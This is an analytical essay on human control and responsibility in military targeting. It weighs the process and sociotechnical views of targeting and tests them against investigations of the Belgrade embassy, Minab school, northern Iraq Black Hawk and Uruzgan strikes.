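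Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, draw the opposite conclusion from similar material. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, they write that "there is no single moral decision maker" in military command. They cite a chain of 24 stages, from the political choice to go to war to the attack itself, taken from *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, an infographic by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The infographic shows the process as an iceberg with only the mission above the water.

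The stages, as UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition, lists them, fall into five groups:

- two at the political level, the decision to intervene and the political guidance
- four at the strategic level, including the target sets and the rules of engagement
- seven at the operational level, from the commander's objectives to target approval
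- five in the planning of the mission, ending with the crew's briefing
- six in its execution, which are the steps of the kill chain

Eighteen of the 24 stages therefore come before anyone starts looking for the target on the day. In one of the strategic stages, which the usual picture of a decision to strike leaves out, political authorities set a number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs special authorisation from a higher level. This number determines who will have to decide on an attack, but it doesn't determine whether the attack is lawful and isn't specific to any building.

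The total of 24 depends on how finely one divides the process, and UNIDIR lists the entries under the heading "task, decision or action". Keeping a sensor on a truck is a task, so the chain contains fewer than 24 decisions. The terms come partly from Western doctrine, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think the underlying ideas apply more widely, because most major armed forces distinguish strategic, operational and tactical command. That is a reason to expect decisions at several levels in non-Western forces too, but not the same boards and legal reviews.

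McFarland's *Targeting Law* (2020) applies the same approach to autonomous weapons. It takes a six-step model process and sets out what people and autonomous systems each contribute at every step. McFarland rejects the view that people would, or even could, be entirely absent from an attack with such a weapon. Most of his opponents can accept that people are always present somewhere in the process and still doubt that those people control the attack.

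### The "wider loop" and its critics

The Dutch government applied the process view to autonomous weapons. In a 2016 statement, it required meaningful human control in their deployment. Under its "wider loop" approach, which two advisory bodies had set out in 2015, commanders can exercise that control when they plan the attack. A person can therefore be "in the loop" without watching the weapon, because the loop includes much of the targeting cycle.

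The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini call this view overly permissive. The problem shows in Roorda's conclusion that weapon systems are "never truly autonomous" unless machines were to take over everything from the setting of goals onwards. If planning an attack counts as controlling it, every weapon that an organised force launches under a plan is under human control, so requiring human control rules out none of them.

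In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini concentrate on three situations. In dynamic targeting, planners may never have considered the target. Where civilians are present, the state owes them care throughout the attack, but once the weapon is operating on its own, the state's agents can no longer affect what happens to those civilians. And when a weapon loiters for a long time, the conditions that justified sending it may no longer hold, especially if the enemy tries to create surprises. They also quote the ICRC, which told states that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what the law requires.

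Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that when staff have chosen a known target in advance, people have made the targeting decision at the planning stage. In such cases they would accept a weapon that proposes the attack and waits for a person to approve it, and that person would only need to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Sharkey rejects this arrangement, which is level 3 on his scale. The critics' position on refinery-type strikes is therefore close to the process view.

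Supporters of the process view can reply that they never said planning was enough. Ekelhof warns that new technology in the targeting process could lead to an unacceptable loss of control, which would make no sense if having a plan guaranteed control. Roorda says that whoever takes the central decision must be convinced that the effects will be lawful, given the situation, the weapon, the quality of the intelligence, the legal and operational requirements, and how things might change before the weapon strikes. If they are not convinced, they have to postpone the attack, cancel it or plan further, for example by shrinking the area, shortening the time or excluding targets that resemble civilian objects. A weapon that loiters for hours over a town would be very hard to justify on those terms.

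Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to exercise control. People who exercise it in advance have time to think but know less about the eventual situation, while those who exercise it at the moment of the attack have current information but may not have time to use it. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping the means to adjust them at the last minute. This meets much of the objection, but it again requires a person to watch the attack, at least where facts may change. It also helps little with the weapons that worry the critics most, because armed forces want autonomous systems partly for places where radio links fail and for events too fast for an operator, as Van Diggelen and colleagues note.

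The reply leaves open how specific an early decision has to be. In van Diggelen and colleagues' examples, a guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship leaves more undecided, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves still more. They find no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, and leave it to expert judgement. Yet the idea of a wider loop depends on that boundary, because planners have decided on an attack only if their instructions were definite enough to settle what the weapon would attack. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the underlying worry as a growing distance "in time, space and understanding" between a human decision and its consequences. Roorda's condition relies on prediction to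 deal with that distance. But a commander may correctly predict that a weapon's effects will be lawful overall without anyone having considered the particular soldier who tries to surrender to it.

The reply also depends on people deliberating in the earlier phases, and they may do so less now than when Ekelhof did her interviews. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, warns that the human capacity for judgement in context may diminish when software guides or dictates parts of these assessments. The pressure to use such software comes partly from a shortage of targets. Ekelhof reports that NATO countries ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. A force that runs out has to either prepare targets much faster or react to whatever appears, without the months of preparation her case depends on. *Modern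 Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, cites a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. Approval is a separate step, but no board could hear its lawyers and intelligence officers on each candidate at that rate.

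## The case that people, sensors and software decide together

The anthropologists and philosophers of technology who hold the sociotechnical view think the process view's list of deciders leaves out the tools those deciders depend on. When the board meets to validate the refinery, its members look at a file with photographs, a category such as "fuel production", coordinates and an estimate of civilian harm. They can weigh only what is in the file, and they didn't choose the sensors, write the categories or design the form. If their ability to decide comes from this whole arrangement, nobody can divide the decision among individuals without leaving out part of what produced it.

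### A photocopier and a ship

Lucy Suchman studied office machines before she studied weapons. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), written at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she describes watching people struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The designers had written a plan of what a user would do at each step, and the machine could detect only a few things, such as a pressed button. When users did something the designers hadn't foreseen, the machine kept displaying instructions that no longer fit their situation.

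She concluded that no plan or rule can determine how it is applied. Someone has to recognise that the situation is one the rule covers, and a second rule for recognising this would itself have to be applied. The legal scholar Kendall (2019) makes the same point about the law of war in *Law's Ends*, arguing that there is no rule for applying rules, so people have to use judgement.

Suchman made the argument at a UN expert meeting in Geneva in April 2016. Under the law, soldiers may attack fighters but must spare civilians. As Suchman (2016) pointed out in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Additional Protocol I defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant. Nobody could sort the people in a street with that definition alone, so soldiers also rely on what the military calls situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around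 them. Suchman thinks the vagueness of such rules is useful when competent people apply them. But a machine's designers must specify unambiguously when it should act, and she argued that nobody can do this for "civilian".

This argument's claim about rules is more secure than its claim about machines. Soldiers and machines both need something beyond the rule, so the point about rules doesn't by itself show that only a person can supply it. The claim that machines can't supply it depends on the technology, and it dates from 2016. Suchman answered the objection that programs can learn from examples by saying that they still depend on data in specified formats. General-purpose models now take in text, images and sound without a designer listing every condition, which weakens her answer. Her demand that proponents produce the evidence still applies, because a program that describes photographs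 well may still fail to distinguish an armed farmer from a fighter trying to look like one.

The view's other main source is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the bridge sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. Another sailor logged the bearings, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. No one on the team worked out the position alone, and the chart spared the plotter a calculation. Hutchins argued that the people and instruments together formed a system with abilities that none of its members had. When the gyrocompass failed, the team had to correct each bearing by arithmetic, and after many attempts they settled into an efficient way of sharing the work that nobody had planned.

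Hutchins's study is good evidence that a group can know something in this way, but weaker evidence that a group can decide, since an officer still had to order the turn. The idea applies to targeting only if what people learn largely determines what they do. That is nearly true of an officer who learns that the ship is heading for a reef. It may also be nearly true of a commander who learns that a truck full of enemy fighters is approaching his troops.

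### The whole weapon system as the unit

Suchman and the philosopher of technology Jutta Weber brought these ideas to the debate on autonomous weapons in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016). They aimed to strengthen the case against automating weapons by widening the "unit of analysis", the thing one examines when asking who or what is autonomous. Most participants in the debate examine either a person or a device. Suchman later wrote, in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), that the unit should instead be the weapon system, "understood as always sociotechnical". Autonomy, in this sense, is a capacity that a particular configuration of people and technologies makes possible, and changing the configuration changes which actions are possible.

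A pilot who bombs a compound at night through cloud could, on a clear day with a good camera and ten minutes over the target, see a child appear and refuse to attack. His training, rank and legal authority are the same in both cases. The ability to spare the child requires the pilot, the camera and the spare time together. A diagram of the targeting process would show the same decision at the same step in both flights.

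For this reason, Suchman distrusts "human-machine teaming" as a general remedy. She writes that it works only if designers preserve the time people need for judgement. Automation elsewhere in the system tends to use up that time, even when the operator keeps the job.

### How a truck becomes a target

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck on a road during a war against an armed group. Much of what determines whether the truck is attacked happens before anyone asks a commander to approve an attack.

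Before anyone selects a target, somebody has chosen what data to collect. A drone records movement from above, and a phone network records which handset contacted which. Suchman (2020), in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, reports that US forces increasingly relied on such phone data, in place of human sources, to target air strikes. The handset's location is then taken to be its owner's, so if he lends it to a cousin who makes a journey, the records show the owner travelling. They don't include the reason for the journey, so nobody reviewing them can take it into account.

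Choices about which data to collect can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. If an army runs it on the phone records of 100,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters, it flags 475 fighters and 4,975 civilians, so fewer than one in eleven of the people flagged is a fighter. If the army instead runs it on a camp of 1,000 people that includes the same 500 fighters, it flags 475 fighters and 25 civilians. An analyst may see the same word, "match", in both cases.

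Someone also has to define the categories. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to make the first training data for Project Maven's drone-video software. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) cites press reports that one of the labels was "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can't show whose side a driver is on, so whoever applied that label had to infer it from something else, perhaps a flag, a mounted gun or the place. A program trained on those labels learns to repeat the inference.

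Engineers call a labelled set of this kind "ground truth" and measure a program's performance against it, so a program can get an excellent score while reproducing its labellers' mistakes. Suchman argues that when officials call a weapon accurate, they confuse whether the missile hits the truck it was aimed at with whether that truck was a lawful target. Better guidance helps only with hitting the truck. She borrows a related distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the US plan for a missile shield in the 1980s. Simulated tests can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the conditions of a real war.

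Robert Work, who announced Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, made the opposite case in 2021. He argued that misidentified targets are the biggest cause of unintended attacks, that people make mistakes all the time in battle, and that there is a moral duty to find out whether artificial intelligence would make fewer. He called this a hypothesis still to be proven. Suchman replies that automated systems can't be better than the human knowledge that goes into them. She is right about the driver's allegiance but less convincing about a tank, because labellers with clear pictures and plenty of time can agree on what one looks like, and a program trained on their work might well outperform an exhausted analyst. Her objection applies best to people, and to objects that are targets only because of who uses them.

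Details of the truck and its driver may then go into a database. Weber studies how the US compiled lists of people to kill, including the "disposition matrix", which combined targets from several agencies, and argues in *'Find, Fix, Finish'* that the logic of data mining and databases encourages analysts to produce possible future targets. The designers of an older, relational database decide in advance what each table will hold, but newer "NoSQL" databases accept records with many different structures, so an agency can store information now and look for a use later. Suchman and her co-authors describe the reasoning behind such searches as "possibilistic", meaning that staff look for people who could be dangerous, whether or not anyone has shown that they probably are. A person still has to move a name from the database to a strike list, but a search can turn up a driver whom no analyst had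 suspected, and without the database nobody would have had to decide anything about him.

By the time the truck appears on a screen, many uncertain steps have been reduced to a short message. Louise Amoore, a political geographer, has argued since 2009 that algorithmic decisions hide political difficulty behind an apparently neutral technical result. In the fictional story from Airwars, somebody had decided which behaviour would raise the suspect's score and where to set the threshold. He scored seven, so a threshold of eight would have kept him from coming up for review. The analyst saw only that he had passed the threshold. Amoore doubts that a "human in the loop" could correct this from outside, because she thinks no such person exists before and apart from the many others whose actions and data make up the system. Her point about hidden doubt suggests a partial remedy. A designer could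 display the threshold, the likely error rate and the other possible explanations, though an analyst with three minutes may not read them.

Video affects its viewers differently from a score. Derek Gregory, another geographer, developed his account of drone crews partly from a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Suchman quotes him as saying that the video feeds create "an intimacy with ground troops" among distant viewers, while the other people in the picture remain strangers. Crews talk to the soldiers they are protecting and share their fear of an ambush, but they can't hear the people in the truck. Suchman also cites Nasser Hussain's observation that drone footage has no sound from the ground, although the operators' headsets are full of talk from analysts and observers elsewhere. In these conditions, a crew may mistake an ordinary movement for preparation to attack. On his blog *Geographical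 Imaginations*, Gregory has also complained that many studies of the kill chain describe what happens behind the screens but include remarkably little about the people on the other side, a complaint that applies to a good deal of sociotechnical writing.

Staff have to resolve the remaining uncertainty by talking. Gregory describes the people and equipment involved as a fragile, noisy network committed to reaching "positive identification", so the participants share a task that ends when they agree on what they are looking at. Hutchins used a computer simulation to explore how agreement can go wrong. In it, several small networks each had to settle on an interpretation of the same event. When the networks exchanged a lot of information from the start, they quickly converged on one interpretation and tended to keep it even when the evidence favoured another. The simulation shows how a group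 can become more certain than its evidence justifies without anyone lying or being careless, though it isn't evidence about drone crews.

The organisation's purpose also affects what its staff find. Jon Lindsay served in Iraq's Anbar province with a US special operations task force that had a mandate to produce targets, and he later wrote an ethnography, a close description from the inside, of how it produced them. In Suchman's summary, the process reinforced the unit's narrow view of the province and its preference for raids, to the detriment of its dealings with the local people who mattered.

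Lindsay observed one unit, and nearly all the evidence for these mechanisms comes from wars against armed groups whose members don't wear uniforms. Ekelhof drew mainly on planned strikes by NATO countries. Some of the disagreement between the two views may come from this difference, because what counts as a refinery doesn't depend on who labels it, while a truck becomes a target mainly because of what analysts believe about the people inside.

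### Agency between people and machines

The international relations scholar Ingvild Bode has turned these ideas into advice for governments. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when staff work with artificial intelligence, agency becomes distributed, meaning that it arises in the interaction and can't be found by studying the people and the machines separately. A decision-support system lets an analyst search through more data than anyone could read, but it weakens the analyst's ability to understand what people in the data were doing, because it strips out much of the context.

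Bode contrasts this with the way American and British forces usually plan. They tend to give machines the tasks that machines do best, keep the rest for people, and expect to get the strengths of both. But according to research on automation that she cites, dividing the work changes it. An operator who used to search for targets now watches a system that is usually right, and people are bad at staying alert for rare failures. Planners would not find this weakness by comparing the operator's old performance with the machine's, because it arises only when the two work together.

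In an earlier book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) argue that routine use of such arrangements can change what soldiers and governments regard as an appropriate use of force, without any treaty or public debate. Their example is the armed drone, which appears to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states. If they are right, an arrangement can also influence later approvals, because the people who give approval have grown used to its results.

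### Is all organised work like this?

Hutchins found distributed thinking on a ship's bridge, and one could also find it in a hospital, a court or a tax office. A surgeon, for example, relies on scans, labels and nurses' notes. If all organised action works this way, we may seem to learn nothing about targeting by pointing out that it does too.

Suchman accepts the general claim. She writes that social theory has undermined the idea that autonomy is built into *any* entity, human or machine. She replies that configurations differ, and that one should ask what human responsibility each allows. This is a fair answer, but it makes distribution a starting point, so the criticism of targeting has to come from particular features of the arrangement, such as how little time it leaves or how it defines a fighter.

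Mistakes are easier to detect in navigation than in targeting. A navigator who plots the ship in the wrong place will probably find out at the next fix, when the lines on the chart fail to meet. When a staff misidentifies a truck as a target, the strike destroys much of the evidence, and the same organisation usually assesses the result. Suchman points to another difference: opponents in war work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Navigators don't face this problem with landmarks. Targeting therefore shares its structure with navigation but lacks much of what makes navigation reliable.

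A related difficulty is how far the arrangement *makes* the target. Suchman draws on the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad, who holds that an apparatus helps to produce the boundaries between the things it reveals, and that observers are part of it. In its strongest form, this view would leave no independent fact for targeting staff to get wrong. Yet Suchman says the network in Uruzgan "tragically misrecognized its target", and she contrasts the engineers' ground truth with truths on the ground, which her criticism depends on. It is safer to say that the apparatus determines whom staff *treat* as a fighter, while whether the driver was one is a separate question that an investigator can try to answer.

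### Which part mattered most?

The theory gives little help to a commander who wants to prevent the next mistake and is deciding whether to fix the camera, the label, the threshold or the analyst. Bode quotes a definition of an "actant", a participant in such a system, as "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". That definition covers every person and device involved, from the general to the headset, so it doesn't identify which one to fix.

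Bode offers a partial answer by placing each practice on a spectrum between human and machine agency. Armed forces could map their practices on it to see which way they are moving. She suggests that more machine agency might be acceptable for sorting data but less so for nominating targets. However, the positions on her diagram are illustrative, and the brief gives no method for measuring them. The spectrum also puts human and machine agency at opposite ends, though Bode considers the idea of separate machine agency problematic because people design the systems and label their data.

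Neither Bode's brief nor Suchman's 2025 chapter offers a way to rank the parts. One could rank them by changing a single part, keeping the others as they are, and counting how many outcomes change. Suppose a staff reviews 1,000 people whom its software has flagged. Replacing the usual analysts with stricter ones removes 10 people from the list, while raising the software's threshold from seven to eight removes 400. In this arrangement, the choice of threshold makes more difference than the choice of analyst. But if analysts had an hour for each case instead of three minutes, the stricter ones might remove 300. The ranking is valid, but only for those changes in that arrangement. This supports the sociotechnical view's main point, that a person's influence depends on the surrounding equipment and procedures. It also shows that one can hold this view and still say that one part mattered more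 than another.

### Can Suchman support a ban?

In her 2016 briefing, Suchman called for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons. Her definition was close to the standard one but covered only weapons that select human targets. When asked whether autonomy comes in degrees, she said there is a "discontinuity" where selecting and engaging targets become so automated that the system no longer requires human control. She called human judgement irreplaceable in determining who is a lawful target.

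This sounds like the premise that she and Weber criticise. If a target emerges from sensors, labels, databases and talk, it is hard to see how selection can be a function that an inspector could locate in either the machine or a person. Yet the briefing contains both ideas, since it ends its main argument by describing autonomy as a capacity of configurations and then proposes a ban on weapons that select.

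The two positions are consistent if one reads the ban as a rule about configurations of people and machines. It would prohibit those that leave no room for a person to judge whether a target is lawful. One can support that rule without believing that the person's judgement settles the outcome in the configurations it allows. Of the three claims in the single-decision premise, Suchman's ban therefore doesn't need settlement. It does need a modest form of location, because a regulator must be able to tell whether the process includes a point where someone can make that judgement.

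The ban has a drawback that follows from her own theory. It wouldn't cover a system in which software finds the driver, scores him and proposes the strike, as long as a person has a real chance to refuse. Weber notes in *»A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence«* that people long concentrated on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control and paid little attention to military data science. The legal theorist Gregor Noll, whose argument Kendall discusses, likewise warns that focusing on the machines draws attention away from the thinking behind them.

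Suchman doesn't directly address the apparent conflict in the briefing or in the 2025 chapter. In the chapter, she does concede that her 2016 argument left open the question of human accountability when forces deploy weapons, and that campaigners narrow the discussion "pragmatically and perhaps necessarily". This amounts to defending the ban as a useful first limit, which is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that a weapon the ban doesn't cover is under adequate human control.

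### From the weapon to the war

In the same chapter, Suchman widens the analysis again, arguing that it should start with whether the war is legitimate. In her view, campaigners for meaningful human control mostly accept that armed forces can fight wars in a rational and controlled way, and ask only that a person stay in charge of the weapon. If the analysis started with legitimacy, the humans who ought to have control would include the citizens in whose name a government fights, and control might extend to refusing to use a weapon at all because the war is illegal.

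Her example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on the war. The government charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use disclosure to challenge the war's legal basis in court. The invasion had already gone ahead despite the leak and worldwide protests. Suchman sees this as showing how weak democratic control over war is, and she calls for institutions that can hold governments to account for starting wars as well as for how they fight them.

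The 24-stage chain that UNIDIR published also begins with the political choice to intervene, so supporters of the process view already count that choice as part of the use of force. Suchman differs in making the war's legitimacy part of what "human control" means. This creates a legal difficulty, because the law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Soldiers may not attack civilians, whether they are taking part in an unlawful invasion or defending their country. If control over a weapon depended on the justice of the war, each side could claim control by calling its own war just, and then look less closely at its own targeting.

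Iraq is also an awkward case for democratic control as a remedy, since the US Congress and the House of Commons both voted for the war. Suchman could reply that the governments had misled legislators, and that prevailing ideas about security shape what voters and legislators will accept. But a well-informed public could still vote for a lawful war, and the vote would not help a drone crew identify the people in the truck.

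## Where the outcome was settled in investigated attacks

Investigations of attacks on the wrong people can be used to test the settlement claim, the idea that one decision settles the outcome. Investigators work out who knew what at each stage and who could still have stopped the attack. A person who could have stopped it didn't necessarily settle the outcome. The pilot on the night flight through cloud, for example, could refuse but had little reason to. For practical purposes, the outcome is settled once the people who can still stop the attack know of no reason to and are unlikely to learn of one.

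### An embassy at the wrong address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply agency building about 500 yards away. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) attributes the mistake to coordinates from the CIA, faulty maps and a review that failed to catch the error.

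George Tenet, the CIA's director, gave Congress the details that July. The target was the only one his agency nominated in the campaign. An officer had the supply agency's street address but not its exact position, so he estimated the position from addresses on nearby streets. Soldiers use that kind of method to find their rough location on a map, and Tenet said it was unsuitable for aiming bombs. The databases that staff used to check for protected places still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Tenet blamed the method of locating the building, the databases, and a review process that detected neither mistake.

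On this account, which the Chinese government has never accepted, nobody decided to bomb an embassy. The intended target was a supply agency, but one officer had matched its name to the embassy's location. Everyone after him approved the agency as the target, and the bombs were dropped on the location he had identified.

One intelligence officer did have doubts. He believed the supply agency was somewhere else, and he told targeting staff in Europe so some days before the attack and again on the day itself. He didn't suspect that the building was an embassy, and nobody stopped the mission. His second warning was probably the last real chance to prevent the attack. He had no authority to stop it himself, and the commanders who did had not heard a reason that persuaded them. The bomber's crew had no doubts about the target, and at night from high altitude they had no practical way to see that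 it was wrong.

The Technology and Society article, by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, uses Belgrade to argue that humans control an attack on a fixed target mainly by approving the target. It concedes that mistakes happen at that level but calls the line of accountability clear. In Belgrade, the decisive error came earlier, when the target was nominated, and the people who approved it were no better placed than the pilot to notice the error unless they checked the coordinates again. Approval may well still be the right place to assign responsibility.

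### A school on an old target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reconstructed what happened from satellite images and from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation:

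- *By 2017*, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base.
- *In 2018*, a satellite image showed a soccer pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground.
- *In 2019*, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database from which staff draw targets. Bloomberg first reported this note.
- *In late February 2026*, the US administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, became one of the recommended targets for the first day.
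- *On 28 February*, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The officials said the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. They said someone had noticed the crucial change seven years before the attack, but the people choosing targets apparently never saw the note. The published accounts mention nobody who questioned the target in the final days.

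The site had been a school for about a decade, so the usual argument for a late check, that facts change between planning and attack, did not apply. Any reviewer who looked at a recent picture could have noticed the playground, whether in January or an hour before launch. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had a team for preventing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and no one from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

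There may have been one more chance to prevent part of the attack on the school in Minab, but accounts of the timing differ. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives 9.45 a.m. as the start of the strikes on Iran and cites the provincial governor as saying the school was hit at 10.45. In an interview on WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Scahill relayed witnesses' accounts of explosions in quick succession. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* instead puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the caption is right, someone who recognised the first mistake quickly enough might have been able to prevent the second strike.

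### What investigators know about Minab, and what people allege

There is strong evidence that old data played a part, although the US government hasn't published it. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told *The New York Times* in March 2026 that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The satellite images and the pattern of damage support their account. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring base. This makes a stray missile unlikely and is what one would expect if planners had treated the school as part of the base.

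There is less evidence that artificial intelligence contributed. Amnesty International reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that US forces were using AI tools to process large amounts of data for the operations. The claim that these tools mattered in this case comes from the unnamed officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on Maven, the military's targeting software, and had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows the software was at fault.

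Nobody has published evidence that software picked out the school by itself, and the classification would have been just as wrong without software. The software may have contributed by saving time. Officials said that before this attack, work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Someone could plausibly have looked at a new picture during those hours, but no one has shown that a slower staff would have done so.

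In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran gave a somewhat different account. It found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the US had gone beyond negligence and acted recklessly, despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

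The two accounts can both be true, but the important choice comes at a different time in each. An uncorrected database entry can lead to an attack without anyone thinking about the building again. A report that a commander is there is new intelligence, which somebody has to receive, assess and act on. If the mission is right about the commander, at least one person made an important judgement late in the process, and the old entry explains less of what happened.

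The Pentagon could help settle this. In March it opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. By October the report was nearly complete, but senior officials wanted to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), published on 22 November by the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, still described the cause as undisclosed.

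### Eight minutes over northern Iraq

In Belgrade and Minab, staff had chosen fixed targets in advance. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots identified a target themselves and attacked it moments later. They were patrolling a zone in northern Iraq where the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi flights to protect the Kurds. They mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-built, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

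A crew member on an American AWACS, a radar aircraft directing traffic in the area, had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone. The controller speaking to the fighters did not pass this on. No one had told the helicopter crews to change their electronic identification code inside the zone, so they were transmitting the code for flights outside it and didn't answer when the fighters queried the inside code. A second electronic check, which should have worked, also failed, and investigators couldn't fully explain why.

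The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and radioed that they were Hinds. They were in fact Black Hawks carrying external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like a Hind's. His wingman made his own pass and reported seeing two. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot announced that he was engaging, and nobody on the AWACS objected.

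The causes named by Air Force investigators included the pilots' misidentification, the AWACS crew's failure to intervene, the failure to include Army helicopters properly in the operation's air planning, and the failure of the electronic identification. The Technology and Society article cites a government investigation that counted 130 human errors.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar, asked why the pilots saw Hinds rather than why they decided to shoot. Once they believed Iraqi military helicopters were flying in the banned zone, little seemed left to decide. They also had reason to expect Iraqi aircraft, since their orders gave them the impression that no friendly aircraft would enter before them.

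Snook attributes the wider failure to "practical drift", in which units gradually replace written procedures with habits that suit their own work. Army crews had become used to flying with little Air Force coordination, and AWACS crews to paying helicopters little attention. These habits caused no disaster for almost three years. They became dangerous when the fighter, helicopter and AWACS crews suddenly had to depend on one another, each assuming that the others were following the original rules.

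The joining claim fits this case better than the other two, because the same pilots identified the helicopters and attacked them within moments. The settlement claim also fits fairly well. The helicopters posed no immediate danger to the fighters, and one slower pass might have saved everyone aboard, even if the codes, the orders and the years of drift had stayed the same. Snook explains why competent pilots were likely to misidentify the helicopters, but does not show that the mistake was inevitable. The pilots' judgement therefore settled the outcome, though the important part of that judgement was how they identified the helicopters, rather than their choice to fire.

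### Three hours of video in Uruzgan

The Uruzgan strike of 21 February 2010, which Gregory used in his account of drone crews, allowed far more time. An American special forces team was operating near a village when aircraft crews noticed vehicles on the road before dawn. A Predator drone, flown by a crew in Nevada, followed what became a convoy of three vehicles for more than three hours. Video screeners at a base in Florida watched the same pictures and typed messages to the crew, who talked by radio to the team in Afghanistan.

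The team's captain, who was the ground commander, couldn't see the video. He came to believe that the vehicles were bringing Taliban fighters to attack his men, and he cleared two helicopters to fire. Their missiles killed as many as 23 civilians.

The screeners had reported at least one child. The Predator crew doubted this, and the description that reached the captain mentioned adolescents instead of children. He also didn't properly understand that the convoy had been travelling away from his team. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, concluded that the captain lacked a clear picture of who was in the vehicles and where they were going. McHale criticised the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and faulted command post staff for failing to analyse the information and help the captain.

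The captain had a real alternative, because he could have asked the helicopter crews to stop the convoy and inspect it. The clearance was his, and he gave it at a specific time, which satisfies the location claim. But he relied almost entirely on a description from people watching a screen thousands of miles away, and he had no easy way to check it.

It is harder to say who decided there were no children. The screeners offered an observation, the crew questioned it, and the people relaying it used words that made it sound less serious. Each could see their own part as ordinary caution about an unclear picture. In Belgrade, an investigator could point to one officer's method of finding an address, which fits the process view. In Uruzgan, the error developed in exchanges between several groups, as the sociotechnical view would predict. Gregory, who worked from the Army's interviews and transcripts,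 thinks commentators have paid too much attention to the Predator crew and too little to everyone else involved.

The helicopter crews were the last people who could have prevented the strike. They saw the vehicles directly, but they had clearance to fire and a description of a hostile convoy, and they fired. They stopped when they noticed women among the survivors. The crews recognised something that others had missed during hours of observation, which supports the case for having someone close enough to see new facts, but they recognised it only after the first missiles had hit.

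### A platoon leader's mistake

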